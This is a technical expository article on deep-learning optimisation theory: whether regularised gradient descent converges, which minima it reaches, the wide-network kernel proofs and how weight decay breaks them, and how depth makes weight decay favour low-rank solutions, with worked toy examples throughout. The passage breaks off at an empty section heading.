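# Regularised gradient descent in deep networks: whether it converges, which minima it reaches and how well they generalise

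## The training problem and the terms it needs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the network's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the direction in which the mismatch falls fastest and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Engineers usually add a small penalty on the size of the weights.

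The training procedure is short and works very well, but there is still no general theory of why. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that today's training methods came largely from trial and error. They add that nothing about the process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight and gradient. The process is hard to explain because a great many simple steps interact, and their joint effect is hard to predict.

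### Network, loss and penalty

A network with L layers takes an input x and computes

x_0 = x,  x_l = σ(W_l x_{l−1}) for l = 1, …, L−1,  f(θ; x) = W_L x_{L−1}.

Each W_l is a matrix of weights, θ is all the weights together, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, such as max(0, z). Most networks also add a constant vector in each layer, which changes little here. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, so a network with L = 2 has one hidden layer, and "deep" means L ≥ 3. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, instead count only hidden layers, so their depth 1 is L = 2 here. Removing σ leaves a deep linear network, whose output is a product of matrices times the input.

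Given N examples (x_i, y_i), the training loss is the average mismatch. With squared error it is

ℒ(θ) = (1/N) Σ ½‖y_i − f(θ; x_i)‖².

One step of gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇ℒ(θ), where ∇ℒ is the gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that practitioners almost never compute the gradient over all the examples. Practitioners instead estimate it from a small random batch at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Plain gradient descent is still the conceptual basis of the methods in use, and much of the theory concerns either it or gradient flow, its limit as the steps become infinitely small.

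Weight decay adds a penalty of strength λ, and the sum is the regularised objective:

ℒ_λ(θ) = ℒ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so a step now takes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇ℒ(θ). Every weight shrinks by the same fraction and is then adjusted to reduce the loss on the data. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the shrinkage is only 0.1 per cent per step, but it adds up over many thousands of steps. Ziyin and colleagues describe the practice as virtually ubiquitous.

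The penalty is used only in training. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, train on ℒ_λ but evaluate the trained network by its outputs alone. Because of the penalty, a lowest point of the regularised objective is not, in general, a lowest point of the training loss. For example, with a single weight w and objective (1 − w)² + λw², the training loss (1 − w)² is zero at w = 1, but the objective is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ), about 0.91 when λ = 0.1.

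### Places where descent can stop

Gradient descent stands still only where the gradient is zero, at a *stationary point*. One small function is enough to show most of the kinds. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²,

which has stationary points at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are *local minima*, because no nearby point is lower. They are also *global minima*, because no point anywhere is lower; both have the value −¼. Adding a slight tilt, 0.1y, lowers the minimum near y = −1 to about −0.35 and raises the one near y = 1 to about −0.15. The higher one is now a *spurious minimum*, a local minimum whose value is above the lowest possible one. Ziyin and colleagues call this a "bad minimum". Both terms describe only the value of the objective, and a network at a spurious minimum may predict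 new data well or poorly.

At the origin the untilted function curves upwards along x and downwards along y. That makes it a *saddle*, and a *strict* one, since it has a direction of strictly negative curvature. A *non-strict saddle* also has a way down, but second derivatives do not reveal it. An example is the origin of ½x² − ¼y⁴, where the curvature along y is zero although the function falls. (Definitions vary slightly at the edges: *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) counts local maxima among the strict saddles, while Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, keep them apart.)

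The distinction matters because gradient descent can take far longer to leave a non-strict saddle. With η = 0.1 and a starting point of y = 0.01, each step near the strict saddle multiplies y by about 1.1, so y reaches 0.1 after about 25 steps. Near the non-strict saddle, each step adds only 0.1y³, and y takes about 50,000 steps to reach 0.1. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) show in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* that deep linear networks without weight decay also have large sets of non-strict saddles.

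### Step size and sharpness

Whether descent can settle at a minimum depends on the step size as well as on the shape of the function. Take the simplest valley, f(x) = ½hx², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, so one step takes x to (1 − ηh)x, and after t steps the distance from the minimum is |1 − ηh|^t times what it was at the start. This shrinks to zero exactly when |1 − ηh| < 1, and for positive h that means

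h < 2/η.

If h equals 2/η, the iterate jumps back and forth across the valley forever. If h is larger, each jump lands farther from the minimum than the last.

In many dimensions, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, replaces h. On a quadratic function, the motion splits into independent one-dimensional motions along the Hessian's eigenvectors, each with its eigenvalue as curvature, so a single direction that is too steep is enough to make descent diverge. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the limit 2/η is 22.2, and the error along the steep direction is multiplied by −0.8 at each step, so it shrinks to zero. At η = 0.11, the limit is 18.2, the factor is −1.2, and descent diverges, even though it still converges along the shallow direction.

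*Sharpness* here means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. Other papers use the word for several related quantities, often suggesting that a less sharp minimum predicts better, but no such claim is assumed here. Weight decay adds λ to every eigenvalue, so on the regularised objective the limit of 2/η applies to sharpness plus λ. Because a network's loss is not quadratic, the limit applies only to its local quadratic approximation. Even so, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to climb to about 2/η and stay there, a regime they named the edge of stability.

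### Fitting the examples and predicting new ones

A network *interpolates* when it fits every training example exactly. It is *overparameterised* when it has more weights than it needs to do this, so many different settings of the weights interpolate. Suppose the examples are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the model is ax + bx². Every choice of a and b with a + b = 1 fits both points, so the line y = x and the parabola y = x² both interpolate.

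The *test error* is the expected error on new data from the same source as the training data. If the source is the line y = x, that line has a test error of zero, while the parabola is wrong by 2 at x = 2. Both have a training loss of zero, so the training loss can't be used to choose between them.

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) uses this to separate two regimes of machine learning. In the classical regime, the model is too limited to fit arbitrary data, and its training loss is a fair guide to its test error. In the overparameterised regime, there are surfaces of interpolating solutions, only some of which predict well. Modern networks are mostly in the second regime. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), deep networks can fit the training set perfectly on most tasks, so nearly all improvement has to come from narrowing the gap between training and test error.

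### A network made of L numbers

A great deal of the theory is already visible in a network so small that each layer is a single number. Its output is w_L⋯w_1 x, and training fits the product to a target m. The objective is

(m − w_L⋯w_1)² + (λ/L) Σ w_i².

Dividing by L makes networks of different depths comparable, because if all the weights equal w, the penalty is λw² whatever L is. The penalty is weight decay of strength 2λ/L in the notation of the general formula. Shamir (2018) studied products of this kind without the penalty in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, and Chen and colleagues study the version with matrices in place of numbers.

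The derivative with respect to w_j is

−2(m − w_L⋯w_1) ∏_{i≠j} w_i + (2λ/L) w_j.

The first term contains the product of all the other weights, so how fast one layer learns depends on the other layers. For example, with L = 2, m = 1, λ = 0.1 and w_1 = w_2 = 0.5, the product of the weights is 0.25, which is 0.75 below the target. The data term contributes −0.75 to each derivative and the penalty contributes 0.05, so a step of η = 0.1 moves both weights to 0.57 and lowers the objective from about 0.588 to 0.488.

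The function the network computes is linear in x, but the objective is not convex in the weights. With λ = 0 and m = 1, every pair with w_1w_2 = 1 fits the data perfectly. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, ¼) give the same output for every input and so have the same test error. The sum of squared weights is 2 for the first and about 16 for the second, so weight decay separates them. The sharpness, which equals 2(w_1² + w_2²) along this curve, is 4 for the first and about 32 for the second. A run with η = 0.1 has a sharpness limit of 20, so it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (4, ¼). When λ is positive, the location of the minima depends on the number of layers.

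This toy model cannot show anything about learning a nonlinear function, and what is true of it is at most a hint about real networks. It is useful for counterexamples, because any general claim about gradient descent in layered models that fails for these L numbers needs an extra condition.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Training converges when the weights approach a fixed stationary point. Too large a step prevents this, but so can the objective itself. The function log(1 + e^(−w)), a standard loss for classification, keeps decreasing as w grows and has no minimum, so without a penalty the weight never settles. Weight decay removes this cause of non-convergence, because the penalty eventually rises faster than the loss falls. Even guaranteed convergence may be too slow to be useful. Shamir proved that, for a product of k scalar weights with standard random starting values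 and mild conditions on the loss, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with k, although none of these objectives has a spurious minimum.

Gradient descent can converge to a point that is not a minimum. Shamir gives the example (w_1w_2 + 1)², whose lowest value is zero. If the weights start with w_1 = w_2 > 0 and the steps are small, both weights always receive the same update, so they stay equal. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) derives the same symmetry for networks with a separate product for each input coordinate. The product of two equal numbers cannot be negative, so w_1w_2 never reaches −1, where the objective would be zero. Descent instead converges to the saddle at (0, 0), where the objective is 1. Random starting weights avoid this saddle in the example, but showing that requires a separate argument.

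Reaching a global minimum does not determine how well a network generalises, as the line and the parabola show. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) calls results on reaching global minima "mostly unrelated to the question of generalization". For squared error, Wang and colleagues divide the space of inputs into cells, one around each training example, and bound the error on new data by three terms: how much the network's output varies within a cell, how far its outputs at the training examples are from their labels, and how badly each label represents the true function across its cell. Perfect training removes only the second term. A good test error does not require convergence either, since practitioners often stop training early, which Belkin notes acts as a form of regularisation.

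The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes these subjects in its alignment agenda for two reasons. First, according to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, training data determine a model's behaviour on only a narrow range of inputs, and the biases of the training process determine what it does elsewhere, including whether a model that seemed aligned in training becomes harmful in use. Second, some proposed safety guarantees hold only if training has converged far enough, so AISI asks whether learning theory can be used to detect that a model is at a local minimum.

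### Four views of what makes the solution good

Researchers have offered four broad explanations of why training tends to produce good networks, and more than one may be partly right.

- Bad minima are rare: nearly every point at which gradient descent can settle has an objective value close to the lowest, so it matters little which one a run reaches.
- Weight decay selects a simple solution: among networks that fit about equally well, the regularised objective is lowest for those with small weights, and in a layered network small weights tend to mean a simple function.
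- The training path selects the solution: the starting weights, the step size and the noise of random batches lead descent to particular solutions even when λ is zero, an effect known as implicit bias.
- Most solutions that fit the data generalise: weight settings that fit the examples and predict well take up far more room than settings that fit and predict badly, so almost any method that finds a fit will find a good one.

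## The view that bad minima are rare

The simplest explanation of why training works is that the training loss has few bad local minima. At a local minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. A network with a million weights has a million independent directions, so one would expect most stationary points with a high loss to curve downwards in at least one of them. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) describes an early attempt to make this precise. Choromanska and colleagues had shown that, for a loss borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, the number of local minima falls exponentially as the loss rises above a certain value. But they needed seven assumptions to reduce a network's loss to this one, and under those assumptions the loss does not depend on the labels.

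Later work sought to show the cleaner result that the loss has no spurious minima and only strict saddles. If a run on such a loss converges to a local minimum, that minimum is global. The results below concern the training loss alone (λ = 0), except where weight decay is explicitly included.

### Why descent does not end at a strict saddle

Let β be an upper bound on the size of the curvature anywhere. Lee and colleagues proved that if the step size η is below 1/β, gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle.

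The proof starts from a quadratic function. Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle along an eigenvector by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature in that direction. This factor lies between 0 and 1 when h is positive and exceeds 1 when h is negative, so the run reaches the saddle only if its starting point has a component of exactly zero along every downward direction. Such points form a set of lower dimension, and a random start has zero probability of landing in it. For ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², the function used earlier, this set is the x-axis.

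This argument covers only the neighbourhood of a saddle of a quadratic. On a more general loss surface, a run might start far away and still converge to the saddle. The stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems shows that the points near the saddle from which descent converges to it lie on a surface of lower dimension. Because η < 1/β, the gradient step has a smooth inverse, so one can trace that surface backwards step by step. Each backward image has zero volume, and so does their union, which contains every starting point that leads to the saddle.

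The theorem restricts where gradient descent can converge but does not guarantee that it converges. Its conditions are also hard for layered networks to meet, because their stationary points come in continuous families, such as the curve w_1w_2 = 1, and their curvature has no upper bound. According to *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017), Panageas and Piliouras extended the result to such families and replaced the global curvature bound with a bound on a convex region that descent never leaves. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) notes that almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence. For example, gradient descent is exponentially slow on Shamir's products of scalars.

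### Loss surfaces with no spurious minima

Kawaguchi proved that in linear networks of any depth and any layer widths, trained with squared error, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. The proof assumes that certain matrices built from the inputs and labels have full rank and distinct eigenvalues, and that the output has no more dimensions than the input. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a shorter proof, which shows that each local minimum of the deep model corresponds to a local minimum of a shallow one. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to any convex differentiable loss, if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. If the loss is not differentiable, local minima that are not global can appear.

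The claim that all saddles are strict fails in deeper networks. Kawaguchi showed that it holds with one hidden layer, but that non-strict saddles exist with two or more. In the network made of L numbers, the loss for L = 2 is (1 − w_1w_2)², which has curvatures of 2 and −2 at the origin, so descent can escape along the direction of negative curvature. For L = 3, every second derivative of (1 − w_1w_2w_3)² is zero at the origin. The loss still falls along w_1 = w_2 = w_3 = s, but only as 1 − 2s³ for small positive s. This saddle is therefore not strict, and the theorem of Lee and colleagues does not apply.

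*Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) shows that, with suitable step sizes, gradient descent on a two-layer linear network converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point. For three or more layers, it shows only that the limit is the best matrix of some fixed rank, and the rank is not known in advance.

Kawaguchi also extended the four properties to nonlinear networks by assuming that each path through the network is switched on or off at random, independently of the input and the weights. Averaging over the switches turns the network into a linear one. A nonlinearity is useful because it responds to the input, so this assumption removes most of what makes nonlinear networks interesting. Kawaguchi lists it among the paper's unrealistic assumptions.

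Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved without this assumption that every sublevel set is connected and unbounded for a class of overparameterised deep networks with piecewise linear activations. A sublevel set contains all the weight settings with a loss at or below some value. Because these sets are connected, all the global minima lie in one valley. A linear example shows why width matters. With one hidden neuron, the loss (1 − w_1w_2)² is zero on two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. With two hidden neurons, the loss is (1 − u·v)², where u and v are vectors in the plane, and the branches join because rotating u and v together by 180 degrees turns (u, v) into (−u, −v) without changing the output along the way.

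Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, in *On the Loss Landscape of a class of Deep neural networks*, proved a related guarantee for the cross-entropy loss used in classification. In their class of networks, one can start from any setting of the weights and follow a path to losses arbitrarily close to zero without the loss ever rising. But the path may cross long flat regions, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not move.

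### The proof for very wide networks

Another argument ignores most of the surface and follows the run itself. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved in this way that gradient descent takes the training loss of a deep network to zero if the layers are wide enough. The idea is to track the predictions instead of the weights. Let u be the vector of predictions on the N training examples, y the vector of labels, and ½‖y − u‖² the loss. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

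d(y − u)/dt = −G(y − u),  where G_ij = ∇_θu_i · ∇_θu_j.

The kernel is the N × N matrix G, whose entry G_ij measures how much a weight change that raises prediction i also raises prediction j. If G stayed fixed and its smallest eigenvalue were κ > 0, the error would shrink at least as fast as e^(−κt). So the task is to show that G hardly changes during training.

The steps are easiest to see with one hidden layer. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) first treated this case in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. Their network has m neurons with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), and an output scaled by 1/√m. They train only the first layer.

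1. At the start, G is close to a fixed matrix K. Here G_ij equals x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. With random weights this fraction is an average over m independent draws, so it lies within roughly 1/√m of its expected value. The matrix K of expected values depends only on the inputs. Its smallest eigenvalue κ is positive if no two inputs are parallel.
2. While the weights stay close to their start, so does G. Moving a neuron's weights changes G only if the neuron switches on or off for some example, and few neurons begin near a switching point. If no neuron moves farther than a distance R of order κ/N², the smallest eigenvalue of G stays above κ/2.
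3. While that bound holds, the loss decays geometrically: ‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−κt)‖y − u(0)‖².
4. While the loss decays like this, the weights stay close. The gradient for one neuron is at most √(N/m)‖y − u‖. Adding this up over the whole run gives a total movement of at most 2√N‖y − u(0)‖/(κ√m), which is of order N/(κ√m) because the initial error is of order √N.

A proof by contradiction avoids circularity in steps 2 to 4, each of which assumes the one before. If some neuron did reach distance R, the loss would have been decaying until the first moment this happened. By step 4, the neuron would then have moved less than R if m is large, which is a contradiction. Requiring N/(κ√m) to be smaller than κ/N² gives m of order N⁶/κ⁴, which is the width in the theorem apart from a factor for the probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸.

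In a deep network, G is a sum with one term per layer. No term has a negative eigenvalue, so it is enough to bound the smallest eigenvalue of one term from below, and Du, Lee and colleagues use the term for the last hidden layer. In a fully connected network, a small deviation in the first layer can grow by a constant factor at each later layer, so the required width is exponential in the depth. In a residual network, each layer adds a small correction to its input. With H layers and corrections scaled by 1/H, a deviation grows by a factor of about 1 + O(1/H) per layer, so its total growth stays bounded and the required width is only polynomial in N and H. Both results require a smooth activation, and in both the loss after k steps is at most (1 − ηκ/2)^k times its initial value.

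This result is proved for deep nonlinear networks, and for unregularised training it is much stronger than the landscape results because it gives a convergence rate. Its weakness is the layer width it requires. According to the paper, in realistic networks the number of weights, not the width of a layer, is a large constant multiple of N.

### What weight decay does to this proof

Step 4 fails under weight decay. Without weight decay, the total movement stays small because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the fit improves. The penalty adds a gradient, λθ, that does not depend on the fit. Even if every example were fitted perfectly, the penalty alone would shrink the weights from θ(0) to e^(−λt)θ(0), a loss of 63 per cent of their initial size by time t = 1/λ. The proof allows each neuron a movement of order κ/N². *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*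 (2020) gives this excess movement as the reason the standard analysis cannot handle weight decay.

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*, worked out what happens instead in the limit of infinite width. They considered networks whose output grows by a factor α^k when all the weights grow by a factor α; for a ReLU network without added constants, k is the number of layers. Shrinking the weights by a factor s then shrinks the gradient of the output by s^(k−1), and the kernel, a product of two gradients, by s^(2(k−1)). Since weight decay shrinks the weights by e^(−λt), the kernel follows

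G(t) = e^(−2(k−1)λt) G(0).

With three layers (k = 3) and λ = 0.01, the neural tangent kernel halves about every 17 units of time, so its smallest eigenvalue cannot stay above any positive bound. The penalty also pulls the predictions towards zero at a rate of kλ. The network first fits the data, then loses the fit at a time of order 1/λ. With squared error and k ≥ 2, its predictions on the training set tend to zero.

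The derivation relies on a conjecture about wide networks that has been proved for polynomial activations and has held up in experiments with common activations. Finite networks also deviate from the theory late in training. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits. The training loss followed the theory until after it reached its minimum, but the fitted function did not keep decaying to zero as the theory predicts.

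There are several ways to repair the theory, but each changes the problem. For networks with one hidden layer, *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis* recovers kernel-like behaviour with weight decay by adding noise to the gradient and rescaling the network. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the penalty that suits the kernel regime as the squared distance from the starting weights instead of from zero. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), an infinitely wide network with weight decay keeps a nonzero output if its scaling lets the kernel change enough during training, but the network has then left the kernel regime. In the experiments of *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), weight decay could break the match between networks and their kernels even at large widths,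 and it improved performance by 1 to 2 per cent. The best convergence proof on this side of the debate therefore leaves out weight decay, which practitioners use and benefit from.

### Spurious minima in wide networks

Wide nonlinear networks can have spurious minima, though for a long time it seemed that they had none. A well-known theorem from the 1990s stated that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons has no spurious minima if it has at least as many neurons as examples. In *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, Ding, Li and Sun (2019) set out to extend this result to deep networks and found that the theorem itself is false.

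They first proved that there are no spurious minima with one or two training examples, for a wide class of activations. The proof failed for three examples, which led them to a counterexample. Their main theorem covers networks of any depth with nearly any smooth activation, and of any width as long as the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. For almost every set of N ≥ 3 inputs of dimension d with d²/2 + 3d/2 < N, there are labels for which the training loss has a spurious minimum.

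The construction chooses weights at which small changes to them can, to leading order, move the vector of predictions into only one half of the space of possible predictions. It then places the labels in the other half, so every small change moves the predictions away from the labels or leaves the distance unchanged, even though distant weights may fit the labels perfectly.

How much this matters depends on the main theorem's conditions. It requires the labels to take exact values, and randomly perturbing them could remove the spurious minimum. Ding and colleagues removed this restriction for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and one-dimensional inputs, where spurious minima exist for a set of labels with positive volume. The condition on dimension also excludes some standard problems, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. MNIST has 60,000 training images of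 784 pixels each, and the theorem would need more than 308,000 images.

The result is much more robust for ReLU and other activations with a straight segment. If every hidden layer is wider than the input and the network can fit the data, spurious minima exist for almost all inputs and labels. In ReLU networks, some of these minima form whole regions. Suppose the constants added in the last hidden layer are so negative that every neuron there outputs zero on every training example. Small changes to any weights leave the network's output at zero, so the gradient vanishes and no descending path starts in the region, whatever the depth or width. This is compatible with Nguyen's connected valleys, because a level path can still lead out. But a random start is very unlikely to fall in such a region. Without added constants and with symmetric random weights, each neuron is inactive on a given example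 with probability one half, so 100 neurons are all inactive with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The kernel proof and the counterexamples are both correct, and both can hold for the same very wide network, because the proof concerns only a small neighbourhood of the starting point. Ding and colleagues say that their result does not mean that overparameterised networks are hard to train. It does mean that a complete absence of spurious minima cannot explain these networks' success.

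A weaker requirement is that local minima be tolerable. *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* proves, with few assumptions, that a nonlinear residual unit of any depth has no local minimum worse than the best linear predictor. *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* constructs datasets on which every local minimum of a fully connected ReLU network is no better than the best linear predictor, while a residual network has strictly better local minima.

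### Paths that descend to infinity

If spurious minima are the problem, one can try to engineer them away. In 2018 Liang, Sun and colleagues proved that, for binary classification, adding a single neuron with an exponential activation and a penalty on its output weight leaves no spurious minima. A version with one training example shows how the trick works, and what it costs. Let f(θ) be the network's prediction and y the label, and train on

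(y − f(θ) − ae^b)² + λa².

At a stationary point, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero. Multiplying the first equation by a and subtracting the second gives 2λa² = 0, so a = 0. Substituting a = 0 into the first equation then gives f(θ) = y, so the original network fits perfectly at every stationary point.

But suppose θ is at a spurious minimum of the original loss, where the prediction is too low by 1. Setting a = e^(−b) corrects the prediction exactly and adds a penalty of λe^(−2b). With λ = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.1 at b = 0 to about 0.002 at b = 2. It keeps falling as b grows, so the spurious minimum has become a descending path along which b increases without limit. A run that follows this path never converges, and the original network is no better than before.

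Penalising b as well would block the path, but it would also bring back the bad local minimum. With θ held at the old minimum, the objective would again reach its lowest value at some finite a and b. That value would be positive, and small changes to θ would not lower it, even though a perfect fit with a = b = 0 exists elsewhere.

Removing both spurious minima and descending paths to infinity is difficult. In *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019) did so for a large class of overparameterised deep networks by designing a special family of regularisers. They showed that the regularisers in this family that might fail form the image of a lower-dimensional space under a well-behaved map, and so have zero volume. Almost any choice from the family therefore gives an objective with neither defect. The theorem shows that such an objective exists, but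 it does not apply to ordinary weight decay, which has a single coefficient for all the weights.

### Saddles too flat to leave

Gradient descent can stall for a very long time even on a loss surface with no spurious minima. In *Training (very) deep ResNets*, Peyré (2026) describes a solvable residual network whose loss has no local minima except global ones, but whose saddles become extremely flat as depth grows. At depth 8, the loss has eight zero-loss minima around a degenerate saddle at −8. Peyré credits the analysis to Raphaël Barboni.

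A simple example has the same geometry. Let all L layers share one complex number z, which represents a rotation and scaling of the plane, and let each layer add z/L times its input to that input. The network then multiplies its input by F(z) = (1 + z/L)^L. If the target is to multiply by −1, the loss is |F(z) + 1|². Its gradient is zero only at the L points where F = −1, which lie on a circle around −L, and at the circle's centre, z = −L. The centre is a saddle, where F = 0 and the loss is 1. This saddle is strict for L = 2, but for L ≥ 3 all second derivatives of the loss are zero there.

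Under gradient flow, F moves in a straight line towards −1. From z = 0, where F = 1, that line passes through the saddle at F = 0, and the run converges there. A run started at z = 0.001i narrowly misses the saddle, and its loss takes about 8 units of time to fall from 4 to ¼ for L = 2, about 575 for L = 8 and about 2,400 for L = 50. As L tends to infinity, F becomes e^z and the saddle moves off to minus infinity. This leaves a descending path to infinity, along which the loss falls from 4 towards a limit of 1.

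Most targets are easier to fit than −1, and the saddle lies where each layer multiplies its input by zero. *Geometry of linearized neural networks* (2016) explains that, in a linear network, stationary points at which the products of layers are invertible are global minima. For nonlinear residual networks, Cont, Rossier and Xu (2022) proved in *Convergence and Implicit Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* that gradient descent converges geometrically to a global minimum when the layers have constant width and a smooth activation, so very wide layers are not always necessary.

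Whether training meets a flat saddle depends heavily on the starting weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) analyses deep linear networks with hidden layers of width w and random starting weights of variance w^(−γ). In very wide networks with γ < 1, training almost certainly starts close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. With γ > 1, the starting weights are smaller, and training starts close to a saddle.

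## The view that weight decay selects a simple solution

An overparameterised network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and the absence of spurious minima in the training loss would not determine which of these fits a run reaches. Weight decay ranks them by their sum of squared weights. With squared error and a small λ, the regularised objective is lowest close to the perfect fit with the smallest sum. Supporters of this view argue that small weights make the function simple, and that simple functions tend to predict new data well. The practice is much older than the theory. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) traces it to 1986, when Plaut and colleagues suggested shrinking a network's weights during training.

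Test error depends only on the function that a network computes, so the argument has to get from weights to functions. The link is the *representation cost* of a function f, the smallest squared norm of any weights that compute it:

R(f) = min ‖θ‖² over all θ for which the network computes f.

Dai, Karzand and Srebro studied the representation cost R(f) for several kinds of linear network in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*. Minimising ℒ + (λ/2)‖θ‖² over the weights gives the same function as minimising ℒ + (λ/2)R(f) over functions, because among all the weights that compute f, those with the smallest norm have the lowest objective. The remaining question is which functions have a low R(f).

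### The cost of a product

In the network made of L numbers, the product p = w_L⋯w_1 determines the function. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the average of the squared weights is at least their geometric mean:

(1/L) Σ w_i² ≥ (w_1² w_2² ⋯ w_L²)^(1/L) = |p|^(2/L).

The least Σw_i² for a given p is therefore L|p|^(2/L), and the weights attain it exactly when they all have the same absolute value. For p = 8 and L = 3, the weights (2, 2, 2) cost 12, which is 3 × 8^(2/3), while (8, 1, 1) cost 66. The objective (m − w_L⋯w_1)² + (λ/L) Σ w_i² thus has the same lowest value as

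(m − p)² + λ|p|^(2/L).

The same penalty on the weights penalises the function differently at different depths. With one layer, the penalty on the product p of the weights is λp², so it is a ten-thousandth as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 1. With two layers it is λ|p|, and the ratio is a hundredth. With ten layers it is λ|p|^0.2, and the ratio is 40 per cent. A deep network is therefore penalised almost as much for a slight dependence on its input as for a strong one, and avoids the penalty only by removing the dependence altogether. In a diagonal network, which has a separate product for each input coordinate, these penalties add up. With two layers, their sum is the absolute-value penalty that statisticians use to find models with few nonzero coefficients.

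### From products to rank

A matrix M stretches certain perpendicular directions by factors σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, called its singular values. The rank of M is the number of nonzero singular values. A low-rank matrix is simple in the sense that fewer numbers are needed to specify it. A 20 × 20 matrix has 400 entries, but 111 numbers are enough to specify one of rank 3.

In a deep linear network, the least total of squared weights that gives the product M is

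min Σ‖W_i‖² = L Σ_j σ_j^(2/L),

where ‖W_i‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W_i, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The sum on the right, without the factor L, is a power of what mathematicians call the Schatten-2/L norm (strictly a quasi-norm when L > 2). Two steps prove the formula.

1. The network can attain this cost. Each layer stretches the directions of M by σ_j^(1/L), and the layers' rotations line up so that the stretches multiply. Each of the L layers then has squared norm Σσ_j^(2/L).
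2. No other weights are cheaper. Let s_j(W_i) be the j-th singular value of layer i. By a classical inequality of Horn, Σ_j σ_j^(2/L) is at most Σ_j ∏_i s_j(W_i)^(2/L). The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means bounds each product over i by (1/L) Σ_i s_j(W_i)², and adding these up over j gives (1/L) Σ‖W_i‖².

The formula requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions. Kamber and Parhi use the formula to show that, for almost every target matrix, all the global minima of the regularised factorisation problem have the same product, so the many weight settings that minimise the objective all compute the same function.

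A table with two missing entries shows why depth favours low rank. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has ones on its diagonal and nobody has observed the other two entries. Filling them with zeros gives the identity, with singular values 1 and 1. Filling them with ones gives a matrix of rank one, with singular values 2 and 0. Both fit the data perfectly, and their costs Σσ_j^(2/L) are:

| Layers L | Identity (1, 1) | All ones (2, 0) |
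|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.15 |
| L → ∞ | 2 | 1 |

The identity has the lower penalty with one layer, ties with the rank-one solution with two, and has the higher penalty in deeper networks. In the limit of infinite depth, the penalty is the rank. The tie at L = 2 occurs because so few entries are known. With enough randomly chosen entries of a larger low-rank matrix, minimising the sum of singular values (the nuclear norm) recovers the whole matrix with high probability. In the small example, filling both gaps with −1 also gives a rank-one matrix with the same penalty, so no penalty on the norm can determine which of the two rank-one matrices is right.

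### What replaces rank in nonlinear networks

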